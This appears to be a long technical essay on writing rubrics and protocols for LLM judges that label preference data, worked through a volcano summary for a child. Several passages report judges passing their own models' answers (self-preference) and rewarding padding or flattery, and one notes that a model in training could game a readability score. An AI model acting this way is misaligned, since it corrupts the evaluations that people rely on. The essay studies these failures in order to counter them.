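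| C3. Explains why volcanoes erupt | Article | "Explains the science well" | More detail looks like a better explanation |
| C4. Explains how scientists spot the warning signs | Article | "Informative" | Every extra fact is informative |
| C5. Explains that old ash turns into good farmland | Article | "Comprehensive" | No answer is ever long enough |
| C6. Nothing contradicts the article | Article | "Accurate and trustworthy" | A confident tone sounds trustworthy |

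A single criterion such as "covers the main points" would be shorter than C3 to C5, but the judge would have to decide what the main points are after reading both answers.

A stricter version of C6, "Everything in the answer comes from the article", would catch invented facts as well as contradictions. But it would also fail an answer that explains a word the article doesn't explain, even though C2 encourages this. With the looser wording, an invented detail can pass if the article doesn't mention the subject. For a medical leaflet, the stricter wording would probably be better despite its drawbacks.

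Before going further, the writer should check that one answer can meet all six criteria. This one does, in 43 words:

> Melted rock rises from deep underground. Gas builds up inside it until it bursts out. Scientists watch for shaking in the ground, so they can warn people to leave. Years later, ash from the volcano turns into good soil where farmers grow food.

If the writer couldn't produce an answer that met every criterion within 60 words, the rubric would require too much, and the judge would end up choosing which criteria to ignore.

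### Wording criteria so that enough is enough

Most of the vague versions in the table name a quality that an answer can always have more of. A graded scale makes this worse. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), for example, has an LLM judge rate stories from 1 to 5 for their suitability for children. A story earns a 4 if it is "appropriate, accessible, and appealing for children" and a 5 if it is "strongly child-friendly in tone, vocabulary, and content". A story that already suits children can gain a point by becoming more childlike in tone. That may be reasonable for stories, but a similar scale in the volcano rubric would reward B's enthusiasm.

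A yes/no criterion has a ceiling. An answer that describes four warning signs passes C4, and so does an answer that describes one. For this to work, the rubric has to state the least that counts as a pass:

- C3 requires the answer to explain what makes melted rock come out of the ground, such as a build-up of gas.
- C4 requires one warning sign, or one way of detecting that an eruption may be near.
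- C5 requires a link between old ash and soil that is good for growing things.

A rubric can also be too strict. *UNSPECIFIC* (2026) allows the judge to answer "yes" only if the text satisfies the constraint explicitly and completely. The judge must answer "no" if the text satisfies it only partly, or if the judge is unsure or has to infer something. This stops the judge from interpreting a criterion loosely to pass an answer it prefers. But a ban on all inference would be too strict for C4. Answer A tells the child that scientists watch volcanoes and can warn people if the ground starts to shake, but it never calls the shaking a "warning sign", so a literal judge might fail it. Stating in the rubric the minimum an answer needs to pass C4 settles this before anyone has seen Answer A.

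C2 also needs a definition, because "technical term" is vague. A workable one is "a scientific word that most seven-year-olds would not know". An explanation counts if it appears in the answer and uses only words that a seven-year-old would know, so "Seismometers, which are seismic sensors" fails. People will still disagree about borderline words such as "ash", and the team should list any that come up in the pilot.

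Yes/no criteria lose information. Two summaries can pass all six even though one reads much better, so the team needs a rule for ties. This is a smaller problem than having a scale on which the longer, more charming answer can keep gaining points.

### What a program can check

Some criteria don't need an LLM judge. The prompts in *VerIF* (2025), a system for checking whether models follow instructions, separate constraints that simple rules can check, such as word counts, numbers of paragraphs and required keywords, from those that need a language model, such as style, tone and anything else that depends on meaning. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) likewise uses its LLM judge only for constraints that simple rules can't verify.

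A program should check C1, because code can easily count words and its count won't depend on whether the extra 70 words in B were worth reading. Someone must write down the counting rule before the labelling run. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) uses one fixed word-count rule, written as a search pattern, for all its length tests. For the volcano request, the rule might be to remove list markers, split the text at spaces and count every piece that contains a letter or a digit, so that a hyphenated word counts once.

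Which text the word count covers matters more than how it treats hyphens. VerIF's prompt requires every length constraint to specify whether it applies to the whole text or only to one part. An answer with a 55-word summary and a 20-word greeting passes C1 if only the summary counts and fails if everything counts. Here the count should cover everything, because the user asked for something short to give to a child, and someone would have to delete the greeting first. Polite phrases then count toward the limit, so the rubric doesn't need a separate rule against them.

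The rule also depends on how the user phrases the limit. A 60-word response satisfies "at most 60 words" but not "less than 60". If the user had asked for "about 60 words", the rubric would need a tolerance. UNSPECIFIC allows 10% either way, or 54 to 66 words here.

Programs also make mistakes. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a checker that split text into sentences at every full stop. Given five sentences of prose and a block of code, it counted eight, because it also split at the full stops inside the code. Numbered lists caused similar errors. Because these errors depend on formatting, a carelessly written counter could replace one surface bias with another. The pilot set should include a few answers with headings, lists and odd punctuation.

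For C2, a program can flag any word, such as "seismometers", that isn't on a list of words young children know. The judge then decides whether the answer explains the flagged words. Keyword searches are much less useful for C3 to C5. A search for "ash" and "soil" would pass "ash buried the soil", which makes the wrong point, and miss "plants grow well where the volcano's dust has settled", which makes the right one.

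### The reading-grade formula

A program can also estimate how hard a text is to read. The best-known estimate is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, worked out for the US Navy:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59.

The result is a US school grade. Longer sentences and longer words both raise it. An invented text with 52 words, 6 sentences and 68 syllables gets 3.38 + 15.43 − 15.59, or about 3.2. Another invented text, with 130 words, 7 sentences and 208 syllables, gets 7.24 + 18.88 − 15.59, or about 10.5.

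The two volcano answers are closer together than that. A averages about ten words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word, which puts it at about grade 3.7. B averages 13 words and 1.4 syllables, which puts it at about grade 6.1. The formula ranks them in the right order, but there are several reasons not to use it as an objective test for C2.

One is that it doesn't measure what C2 requires. Replacing "melted rock" in A with "magma" would leave the child with an unexplained term, but it would hardly change the grade, since "magma" is short. Explaining a term can even raise the grade by making the sentence longer.

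Courtesy can also lower the grade, because short sentences like "What a wonderful question!" reduce the average sentence length. Removing B's first two sentences and its last one, which contain only praise and courtesy, would raise its grade from about 6.1 to about 6.5. The difference is small, but a formula that rates B as easier to read with the flattery left in shouldn't determine the score on a criterion meant to ignore flattery.

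The formula is also based on how Navy personnel read. Kincaid and colleagues tested 531 of them on 18 passages from training manuals, each with every fifth word missing. They assigned a passage to a grade if half the people reading at that level could fill in at least 35% of the gaps. The passages ranged from grade 5.5 to grade 16.3. A seven-year-old in the United States is usually in first or second grade, well below that range. Kincaid and colleagues describe the new formulas as "specifically for Navy use" and put the accuracy of readability formulas at no better than one grade level. They also point out that a writer can easily lower a score by cutting sentences in two. A model in training could learn to do this too.

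The formula is still useful for flagging answers that a person should check, though the judge doesn't need to see the grade. An answer that scores far above the others in the pilot set may contain a word missing from the C2 list.

### How well judges rate text for children and lay readers

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether LLM judges are a good replacement for crude formulas, and much of it concerns adults.

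*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared readability formulas and language models with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The Flesch–Kincaid grade had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings. The best of the eight formulas, which checks words against a list of familiar ones, reached 0.37. Five language models had correlations between 0.45 and 0.56.

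Cachola and colleagues give examples in which the Flesch–Kincaid formula and a language model disagree about readability. The formula gave a children's summary about wind power a grade of 16.5, beyond a four-year degree, probably because of long but familiar words such as "electricity". The model gave it 4 out of 5 for readability. A medical abstract with acronyms such as "GCDC" got a grade of 10.0 from the formula and 1 out of 5 from the model. But the prompt told the models to assume an adult reader, and Cachola and colleagues say their conclusions don't cover judging the age level of educational material.

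Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) come closer to the volcano task in *Readability Reconsidered*. One of their five collections contains school science explanations labelled by grade, from 1 to 12. An LLM judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the grades, compared with 0.48 for a simple count of difficult words and 0.40 for the best formulas. The researchers also sorted the reasons people gave for 90 judgments of reading level. Word choice was the most common, which supports C2. People mentioned examples and analogies mainly when they judged a text suitable for elementary school. This suggests that an analogy can help a child, but not that a 60-word summary must include one.

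Length affected the human judgments too. People tended to assign GPT-4's longer explanations to higher levels of education (a correlation of 0.46). This counts against long answers, so a judge that copies people's sense of readability won't necessarily favour length, but it may reach the right result by reacting to length instead of readability.

Judges don't always beat formulas. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) tested five open-weight models on four collections with levels assigned by people. The table compares their chosen model set-up with the best formula on each collection, using rank correlation with the human levels, where 1 means the order matches perfectly.

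| Texts | Best formula | LLM judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English texts for ages 7 to 16 | 0.649 | 0.719 |
| Slovenian school textbooks | 0.442 | 0.753 |
| News articles rewritten for US grades 2 to 12 | 0.948 | 0.788 |
| Articles rewritten for three levels of English learner | 0.595 | 0.514 |

The formula that did so well on the news articles was just average sentence length. Shortening sentences was one of the main ways editors had made the articles easier, so the formula was close to a direct measure of the editing.

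The judge led on texts for ages 7 to 16, but it was much worse at assigning each text to the correct age band than at ordering the texts, which it did fairly well. Its weighted F1 for exact assignment was 0.32, where 1 is perfect. This matters for a question like "Is this suitable for a seven-year-old?", which depends on the exact band. A judge may correctly rank A as easier than B without being able to tell whether either is easy enough.

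Defining each level in the prompt helped the judge agree with the human levels. When Thieffry and Martinc removed the definitions, agreement fell for every model tested this way and for every collection. For one model, the average correlation dropped from 0.598 to 0.465. "Suitable for a seven-year-old" is a label without a definition, and C2 supplies part of the definition.

An earlier study, Grossman and Chen's *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), found that prompting a model isn't enough by itself. They tried an existing prompt with ten open models, and it beat the best readability formula on only 6 of 14 datasets. Their own method puts the model's score and a formula's score on the same scale and adds them, giving the model more weight when it reports more confidence. This combination beat formulas alone on all 14 datasets. They also warn that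 models may struggle with very short texts and with children's stories. That warning applies to a 60-word summary for a seven-year-old, which is very short and close to a children's story.

Judges and formulas can even disagree about the direction of a trend. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) applied both to the abstracts of a leading machine-learning conference from 1987 to 2024. Every formula showed the abstracts getting harder to read. Six language models rated their readability as about constant until a jump after 2022, when AI writing assistants became available. The paper's explanation is that LLM judges respond to the surface smoothness of AI-assisted writing and give too little weight to difficult words and sentences. If that is right, "Is this easy to read?" is a risky question to ask about a polished answer like B.

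None of these studies had seven-year-olds read anything, and most of the models they used are well behind the best of late 2026, so stronger judges may do better. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) found that three newer models agreed 85.3% of the time on whether answers suited a young user, but the models could share the same mistake. C2 avoids much of the difficulty because the judge has to find the technical terms and look for an explanation of each, not estimate a reading level. That task is narrower, and a person can check it.

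### When warmth belongs in the rubric

Tone sometimes matters, even though the six criteria leave it out. A child who asks a chatbot why a pet died needs a kind answer as well as an accurate one. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) benchmarks safety for children aged 7 to 11, and its judge's instructions require good answers to be supportive as well as safe, truthful and suited to the child's age. That makes sense when the user is a child and some of the subjects are sensitive.

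The volcano request is different because somebody wants a short text for a child to read, and nothing suggests that the child needs reassurance. B's opening compliment may even be aimed at the wrong person, since it praises "a young reader" for a question that an adult probably typed. A friendly text may keep a child reading, which is a reason to include a tone criterion, but the user didn't ask for a friendly text, and A's plain tone isn't cold. *ELI-Why* (2025), a study of explanations written by language models, offers support for both sides. It cites guidelines for children that recommend examples and personification, but also findings that learners often consider model answers too long. It isn't clear that this child would benefit from a more charming text if it were also longer.

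Suppose the user had asked for "a friendly summary". The rubric would then need a seventh criterion, and "warm and friendly" would be a poor one because each additional kind phrase makes an answer warmer. A better version is:

"The answer has a friendly tone. Plain, kind wording is enough. Further compliments, thanks or offers of help earn nothing extra."

The judge answers yes or no. C1 still applies, so friendliness has to fit within the 60 words. The team should add two passing examples, including a restrained one. Otherwise, the judge may use the more effusive answer in the pair as its standard for friendliness.

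Often the underlying worry is that an answer might upset or belittle the reader. A negative criterion handles that well, such as "Nothing in the answer would frighten, scold or talk down to a seven-year-old." An answer that passes can't score higher by adding charm. Volcanoes can be frightening, so this criterion would be defensible for a text about them even if the request didn't ask for friendliness.

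A rule against politeness would be a mistake. Lukassen and colleagues found that some strong judges already penalise cheerful wording. A criterion such as "contains no compliments" would also fail a good 50-word summary that begins with "Great question!"

### What a reference answer adds

So far the judge has received only criteria. Teachers who mark exams usually also get a model answer, and a recent experiment suggests that the model answer may matter more than the criteria.

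Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams in eight subjects. They included short answers, essays, translations and drawings, which the models described in words. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first extracted a scoring standard for each question from the published exam documents, including the official answer and criteria with defined levels where available. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered the questions at three settings of reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. Lin added a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers as checks on the scale. The six combinations of model and setting each graded all eight sheets three times, for 3,456 grades.

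The checks worked. The blank sheet got zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. To measure whether the judges gave the same answer the same score, Lin used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which can be written as

ICC = σ²(answers) / [σ²(answers) + σ²(judges) + σ²(residual)].

Here each σ² is the variance in the scores due to one source. An ICC of 1 means the score depends only on the answer and the judges are interchangeable. With the full rubric, the judges were nearly interchangeable. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance and differences between judges for 0.2%. More reasoning effort raised the scores of Luna's answers by up to 0.143 of full marks, but it barely changed the scores either model gave as a judge. Six configurations of stronger models graded no more reliably than the cheap ones.

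Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the same judges grade the same answers again. Removing the criteria and levels but keeping the official answer barely changed reliability, with an ICC of 0.888 compared with 0.880 for the full rubric. When Lin removed the official answer too, the ICC fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

The loss was uneven. The judges could work out the answers to a maths question and a civics question themselves, and on those they separated good answers from bad about as well as before. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of its earlier size. The judges' reasoning effort also began to matter, presumably because they now had to solve each question before grading it.

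This result is only limited evidence against using criteria. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, so without criteria the judge had nothing to grade them against. Only five questions showed a real spread between the answers. No human graded anything, so the experiment measures consistency rather than correctness. An exam's official answer also often contains the criteria already. For example, if the key to a geography question names two causes, a judge can tell that an answer needs both.

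### Length in the exam study

Lin also looked for a preference for length. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, and the median correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74 for each of the six judges. Taken alone, this correlation is easy to misread as strong length bias.

When the two writers are compared, however, the much longer answers did not score much higher. Claude Sonnet 5's answer sheets averaged about 520 characters per answer, 2.3 times Luna's 230 or so, but Sonnet's average score was 0.875 and Luna's was 0.868. Luna's three sheets scored from 0.790 to 0.934, though they were almost the same length. At high effort, Luna's answers scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's and were less than half as long.

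Lin's explanation is that, among answers to the same question, the one that covers more of the rubric is usually both longer and better, while a writer's wordy style doesn't raise its scores. This is plausible and matches the distinction Hu and colleagues draw between added information and length alone. But the comparison rests on two model families. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse in substance, a small bonus for length could have raised their scores to match Luna's, and nobody can rule that out without human marks. The comparison also covers only grading with the full rubric, so it can't show that the rubric removed a preference for length. These judges might not have had one without it.

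### Requests with many good answers

Lin's result has limited application to summaries, because a summary has thousands of correct versions, while an exam question about a chemical reaction may have one correct answer. In the exam study, the six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another whether the judges had a detailed rubric, less guidance or none. The essays may have been that similar, or the judges may have been unable to tell good prose from mediocre prose, and Lin's data aren't enough to determine which.

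The 43-word summary given earlier could serve as a reference answer for the volcano request. It contains the three main points, so it would help a judge that hadn't read the article. But it would also introduce features that nobody meant to require. The summary mentions shaking ground, so a judge might mark down an answer that mentions escaping gas instead, even if the article covers both. A judge might also prefer answers with the same plain tone, or treat 43 words as the ideal length. A long, cheerful reference answer would favour B for the same reason. A judge also can't work out from a reference answer alone that the limit is 60 words rather than 50 or 80.

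For requests like this, it is safer to keep the facts from the reference answer and drop its wording. C3 to C5 give the judge the content that an exam key would supply, and any wording that conveys it can pass. The judge also needs the article to apply C6. If a team includes reference summaries, it should provide two or three that differ in length and tone, and label them as examples. This may not fully prevent the judge from rewarding resemblance to them, so the team should test for that in the pilot.

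### Criteria that a first draft leaves out

When a request has no single official answer, the judge depends on the list of criteria to cover everything important. One careful person can write that list for a 60-word summary, but it is much harder for a long professional document, and teams often ask a model to write the list.

In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) measured what such a model misses. Their tasks came from company mergers and other business deals, and involved reading a folder of contracts and writing a report on the risks. Experts had written a rubric for each task. The researchers developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, whose expert rubrics had between 58 and 73 criteria. One call to GPT-5.6 Sol, with the instructions and documents but not the expert rubric, produced criteria that matched 78.2% of the experts' on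 average, but only 66.1% for a review of company governance.

Asking for more criteria of the same kind added at most 1.5 percentage points. Changing what the model searched for helped more. Going through the contracts one provision at a time added 10 points, following each person or company across the documents added 9, and starting from stated facts added 6. The full system combined these searches with free-form drafting and a step that restored missing details. Its criteria covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria, averaged over the four tasks.

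That pool was far too big to use, with 336 to 478 criteria per task. When the system chose the best 60 without seeing the expert rubric, coverage fell to 34.9%. Choosing 60 with the expert rubric in view reached the full 87.6%, so the right criteria were in the pool but the system ranked them too low. It favoured criteria that resembled many others in the pool, so a repeated requirement scored well even if it added nothing new, and an important one that appeared only once could rank near the bottom.

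The numbers are provisional because there were only four test tasks and a model from the same family decided which criteria matched. The pattern is still a useful warning for rubrics meant to limit surface features. "Clear", "engaging" and "well organised" suit almost any request, so a model is likely to suggest them often. A ranking by repetition would then put them above a criterion like "Explains any technical term", which might appear once.

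The writer of the volcano rubric can use the search method on a small scale. The writer goes through the request phrase by phrase, asking what each one requires, and then through the article paragraph by paragraph, asking what a child would lose without each one. A model can do the same and propose additions. The writer then keeps a criterion only if it covers something the others miss, however often the model suggested it. "Mentions that scientists watch volcanoes" would go because C4 already covers it, and "uses words a child can understand" because C2 does. "Is well structured" would go because nothing in a request for 60 words requires it.

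## Judging the answers against the rubric

After freezing the rubric, the team still has to decide whether the judge reads one answer at a time or both together, applies the criteria one by one or all at once, and looks for evidence before or after giving a verdict. These choices affect how easily length and tone can sway the result, and they can change the number of model calls fivefold.

### One answer at a time or both together

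In pointwise judging, the judge scores each answer alone and a program compares the scores. In pairwise judging, the judge reads both answers and picks the better one, either overall or on a single criterion.

Pointwise and pairwise judging can give different results on C4, which requires the summary to explain how scientists spot the warning signs. A pointwise judge passes A for mentioning the shaking ground and, in a separate call, passes B for mentioning the seismometers, so C4 doesn't affect which answer wins. A pairwise judge that has to say which answer explains the warning signs better will look for a difference and find one in B's longer account. The pairwise question can therefore reward detail beyond what the yes/no criterion requires. To prevent this, the prompt should allow ties and tell the judge to declare one whenever both answers meet the stated minimum.

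Pointwise judging keeps the ceiling, at the price of more ties.

Pairwise judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so a careful team runs each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. For the volcano request, a program counts the words for C1 and a model judges the other five criteria. The table gives the number of calls for 10,000 pairs.

| Protocol | Calls per pair | Calls for 10,000 pairs |
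| --- | --- | --- |
| One overall comparison, in both orders | 2 | 20,000 |
| Each answer alone, five criteria together | 2 | 20,000 |
| Each answer alone, one criterion per call | 10 | 100,000 |
| Both answers compared on one criterion per call, in both orders | 10 | 100,000 |

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that using one call per criterion raises the cost far less than it raises the number of requests. They had three fast, cheap LLM judges check 5,003 text-criterion pairs. At the prices they paid, 100,000 such calls would cost about $37 with GPT-5.6 Luna, $83 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $410 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Including a long article in every prompt would raise those figures, as would using a stronger judge. Still, for a dataset of this size, cost alone is a weak reason for judging all the criteria in one call.

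### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

The traditional argument for separate calls is that they reduce the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a piece of work affects the marks for each part. If a judge checks B against all five criteria in one response, a good impression from the cheerful opening may carry over into its verdict on technical terms. Separate calls stop a favourable verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, although the judge still sees the opening in each call.

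In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues reported a further problem with long lists. They gave six judges 500 conversations and a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In some calls the judge received one rule and decided whether the model's response violated it. In others it received all 57 and gave a verdict on each, then on the whole set.

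Depending on the judge, verdicts on between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules changed by a statistically significant amount when the judge saw the full list of rules instead of one rule alone. Almost all the changes were towards leniency, meaning that the judge found fewer violations with the full list. In one case, a response told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but it found no violations of any rule when it saw the full list.

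Some of the largest changes were on style rules, including "Be concise and conversational" and "Be warm". So a judge may be especially lenient about wordiness when brevity is one item on a long list.

To measure the effect over a whole ruleset, Liao and colleagues code each verdict as 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation. A judge is consistent on a conversation if

Y(ruleset) = max Y(rule i),

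where the right-hand side is the highest value among the verdicts on individual rules. One violated rule is thus enough to violate the set. When the individual verdicts came from separate calls, the judges broke this equation in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57.

Part of that rise occurs because a longer list gives the two methods more chances to disagree. Suppose a separate call for each rule reports a violation 2% of the time, independently of the other rules, and a single call with the full list reports none. The two methods will then disagree on 4% of conversations with two rules and 68% of those with 57, even though the judge is no more lenient about any one rule on the longer list. For a rubric with five or six criteria, the lower end of the range is a better guide.

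No one knows which verdicts were right, either. A judge that sees only "Be creative" may fault a plain factual answer that the rest of the Model Spec would allow. Leniency also does little harm to a preference label if the judge is equally lenient toward both answers. But in the volcano example, only B has unexplained technical terms, so a lenient judge would deny A an advantage it deserves.

Making the judge write a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict doesn't reliably give the benefit of separate calls. It reduced inconsistency for three of the six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. The overall verdicts almost perfectly matched the rule-by-rule verdicts in the same response, so the judges must have assessed the individual rules differently than they did in separate calls. Training a judge to agree with its own separate verdicts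 reduced the inconsistency, as did rewriting the rules to be clearer.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on a reasoning prompt. Reasoning made judges' verdicts on single constraints more accurate, but not always more stable. Judges that did well overall could be less reliable on the rarer answers that met a constraint only partly or not at all. Those answers matter most in a preference pair, because a criterion separates two answers only when one of them fails it.

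In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch compared judging one criterion at a time with judging with the whole rubric in view. Their LLM judges used both modes on nine sets of texts from seven benchmarks with human judgments. The study mainly asked whether cheaper "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, could replace the LLM judges, and found that they often could in both modes. This suggests that the choice of mode doesn't greatly change a judge's performance, though the study didn't test which mode is less affected by length or politeness.

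In the same study, different judges also made the same mistakes. When one of the decision models was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges repeated its error more than 85% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent. Asking a second model the same question therefore catches fewer mistakes than one might expect.

### When the judge's own model wrote an answer

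Preference datasets often contain answers from the judge model itself or a closely related one. The judge may favour these answers whatever their length or tone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that written criteria don't prevent this, even when they are objective.

Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that an answer really fails, and counted how often the judge passes it anyway. Their measure is

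ratio = (rate of wrong passes for the judge's own answers) ÷ (average rate for unrelated models' answers).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, a benchmark whose criteria a program can check (such as "no commas"), 11 of 12 judges scored above 1, though the excess was statistically significant for only two. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20. This is less alarming given that GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall and it rarely misjudged unrelated models' failures. But the excess remained when the researchers compared answers that were about equally hard to judge, except among the easiest ones.

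On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the smallest Gemma judge gave its own answers a relative bonus of nearly 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 gave its own more than 4. The baseline was a majority vote of five judges, because the true scores were unknown. Criteria about communication produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy, which is another reason to be careful with criteria about tone.

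On IFEval, self-preference was much worse in pairwise comparison than in pointwise rubric judging. It was slightly higher with one criterion per call than with all criteria in one call, possibly because a narrow question makes a failure easier to excuse. This small difference is in the opposite direction from Liao and colleagues' result, but it matters little if the team can choose a judge from a model family that wrote neither answer. A majority vote among judges from several families also reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

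### The order of options and criteria

Pointwise judging avoids the question of answer order, but the rubric still has an order. A marking scale can run from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1, and a prompt with several criteria has to list one of them first.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues tested both kinds of order on six open-weight judges in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (February 2026). They rotated the five options so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by position would choose each one 20% of the time. When marking news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose all five about equally often. Because the bias differs between judges, a team can't correct for it without measuring it in its own judge.

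For five of the six judges, the bias was smallest with three or five options and larger with two or nine. The two-option result may not apply to yes/no criteria, because Xu and colleagues built the shorter scales by picking evenly spaced descriptions from the five-point one, so a middling summary may have fitted neither of the two options. An answer is much less likely to fall between the options of a question like "Does the answer contain an unexplained technical term?", but nobody has tested whether such questions remove the bias.

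When criteria share a prompt, their order also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues ran 60 tests, each on one judge and one criterion, and in 58 of them the score depended significantly on the criterion's position in the list. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

These shifts can change which answer wins. On prompts with four candidate answers, averaging over rotated option orders instead of repeating one fixed order changed the top answer 15–41% of the time. Some of those answers were presumably close already, but length and courtesy are also most likely to decide the label when two answers are close.

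Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options did almost nothing. Giving it two worked examples, one near each end of the scale, cut the bias by about a third. Averaging over several orders worked best. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, while repeating a single order ten times gave 8%. The improvement was reliable only for judges with a strong bias.

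Scoring the volcano rubric one criterion per call makes the order of the criteria irrelevant. If the criteria share a prompt, the team should use the same order for answers A and B, since otherwise the difference between their scores will include the effect of the different orders. The frozen version of the rubric should include any shuffled orders and the random seed that produced them.

### Evidence before the verdict

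In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4 became less accurate on misleading pairs when it explained its reasoning freely before choosing. A stricter procedure makes the judge collect quotations first and then score only what it has collected. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call their version Proof-Before-Preference. It has three steps:

1. The judge writes a short note on each answer for each criterion, and supports every note with a quotation or a reference to the exact passage. It gives no scores and no verdict. The notes are then locked, so the judge can't edit them.
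2. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the locked notes.
3. The scores are added up to rank the answers, and the judge writes a one-sentence justification that has to refer to the notes.

Tapwal and colleagues compared this with a direct verdict and with a protocol called structured chain-of-thought, in which the judge reasons through preset criteria but nothing is locked. Both structured protocols used the same four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the same model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so a fair judge would have no reason to prefer either. The researchers then padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more assertive.

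The table shows how much more often the judges chose the altered summary, in percentage points, and how often their explanations reflected the alteration, for example by praising padding as detail. Each range covers the five judges.

| Protocol | Padding: extra wins | Padding: explanations echoing it | Assertive tone: extra wins | Assertive tone: explanations echoing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
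| Direct verdict | 4–11 | 30–55% | 4–11 | 48–67% |
| Preset criteria, nothing locked | 9–14 | 48–70% | 8–14 | 50–70% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 0–2 | 15–26% | 0–2 | 18–26% |

The middle row is surprising because fixing the criteria in advance made these judges easier to sway than giving them no criteria at all. The judges apparently used the criteria to justify an existing bias, counting padding as completeness and an assertive tone as fluency. Conciseness was also a criterion and should have counted against padding, but the padded summary still gained. A judge can therefore interpret a rubric in favor of the longer answer even when the rubric is sensible, fixed and written without sight of the answers.

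However, that result is about vague criteria, so it doesn't show that a rubric like C1 to C6 would make matters worse. A judge can mistake padding for completeness, but would struggle to find it relevant to C5's point about farmland.

The experiment also doesn't show which part of Proof-Before-Preference produced its effect, because the protocol adds quotations, locking and separate scores together. (The paper describes the unlocked protocol as producing notes and scores too, but the printed prompt includes no instruction to produce either.) When nothing distinguished the two summaries, the locked judges declared a tie in 82–94% of cases, compared with 71–84% for preset criteria and almost none for the direct verdict. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but the experiment doesn't show whether these judges would still find a real difference between unequal answers. Tapwal and colleagues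 tested only summaries and reported no confidence intervals, and their judges are far weaker than the best of 2026.

Even so, this evidence is enough to justify adopting the procedure, because it needs only three calls per pair, or 30,000 calls for 10,000 pairs. *Rulers* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related design that combines a locked rubric with scores tied to evidence, and lists reasoning that nobody can check among the main failures of LLM judges.

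In its notes on the volcano answers, the judge would quote B's clause about ash turning into rich soil for C5 and record that A has no such passage. For C2, it would list "magma" and "seismometers" from B and record that B explains neither word. A program can catch invented quotations by checking that each one appears in the answer. But a quotation doesn't show that the criterion is met, as Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers. For example, the judge could quote B's sentence about seismometers and wrongly call it an explanation.

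A team can also leave the full answers out of the scoring call, so that the judge sees only the notes. B's compliments then couldn't affect the scores unless the judge had quoted them in the notes. This would need testing, because a judge that missed something in the first step couldn't recover it in the second.

### The case for comparing answers directly

The evidence so far mostly favours judging answers separately, on narrow criteria. But many qualities are hard to reduce to a list, and people find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to give either one a mark. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in law.

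The researchers took 30 tasks modelled on the work of large law firms, such as drafting a clause or analysing a court order, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality. They prompted it for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including depth, precision and nuance. 51 lawyers judged the answers. Each lawyer scored the answers to some tasks with a detailed rubric written by legal experts, and compared the answers to other tasks in pairs without a rubric.

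Comparisons recovered the intended order much better than rubric scores did. When the researchers pooled the judgments for each task and ranked the three levels, the average correlation with the intended ranking was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. Pooling widens the gap. A single comparison favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores, with ties counted as half. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, against 4.7 for a rubric score. All eight LLM judges tested also did better with comparisons.

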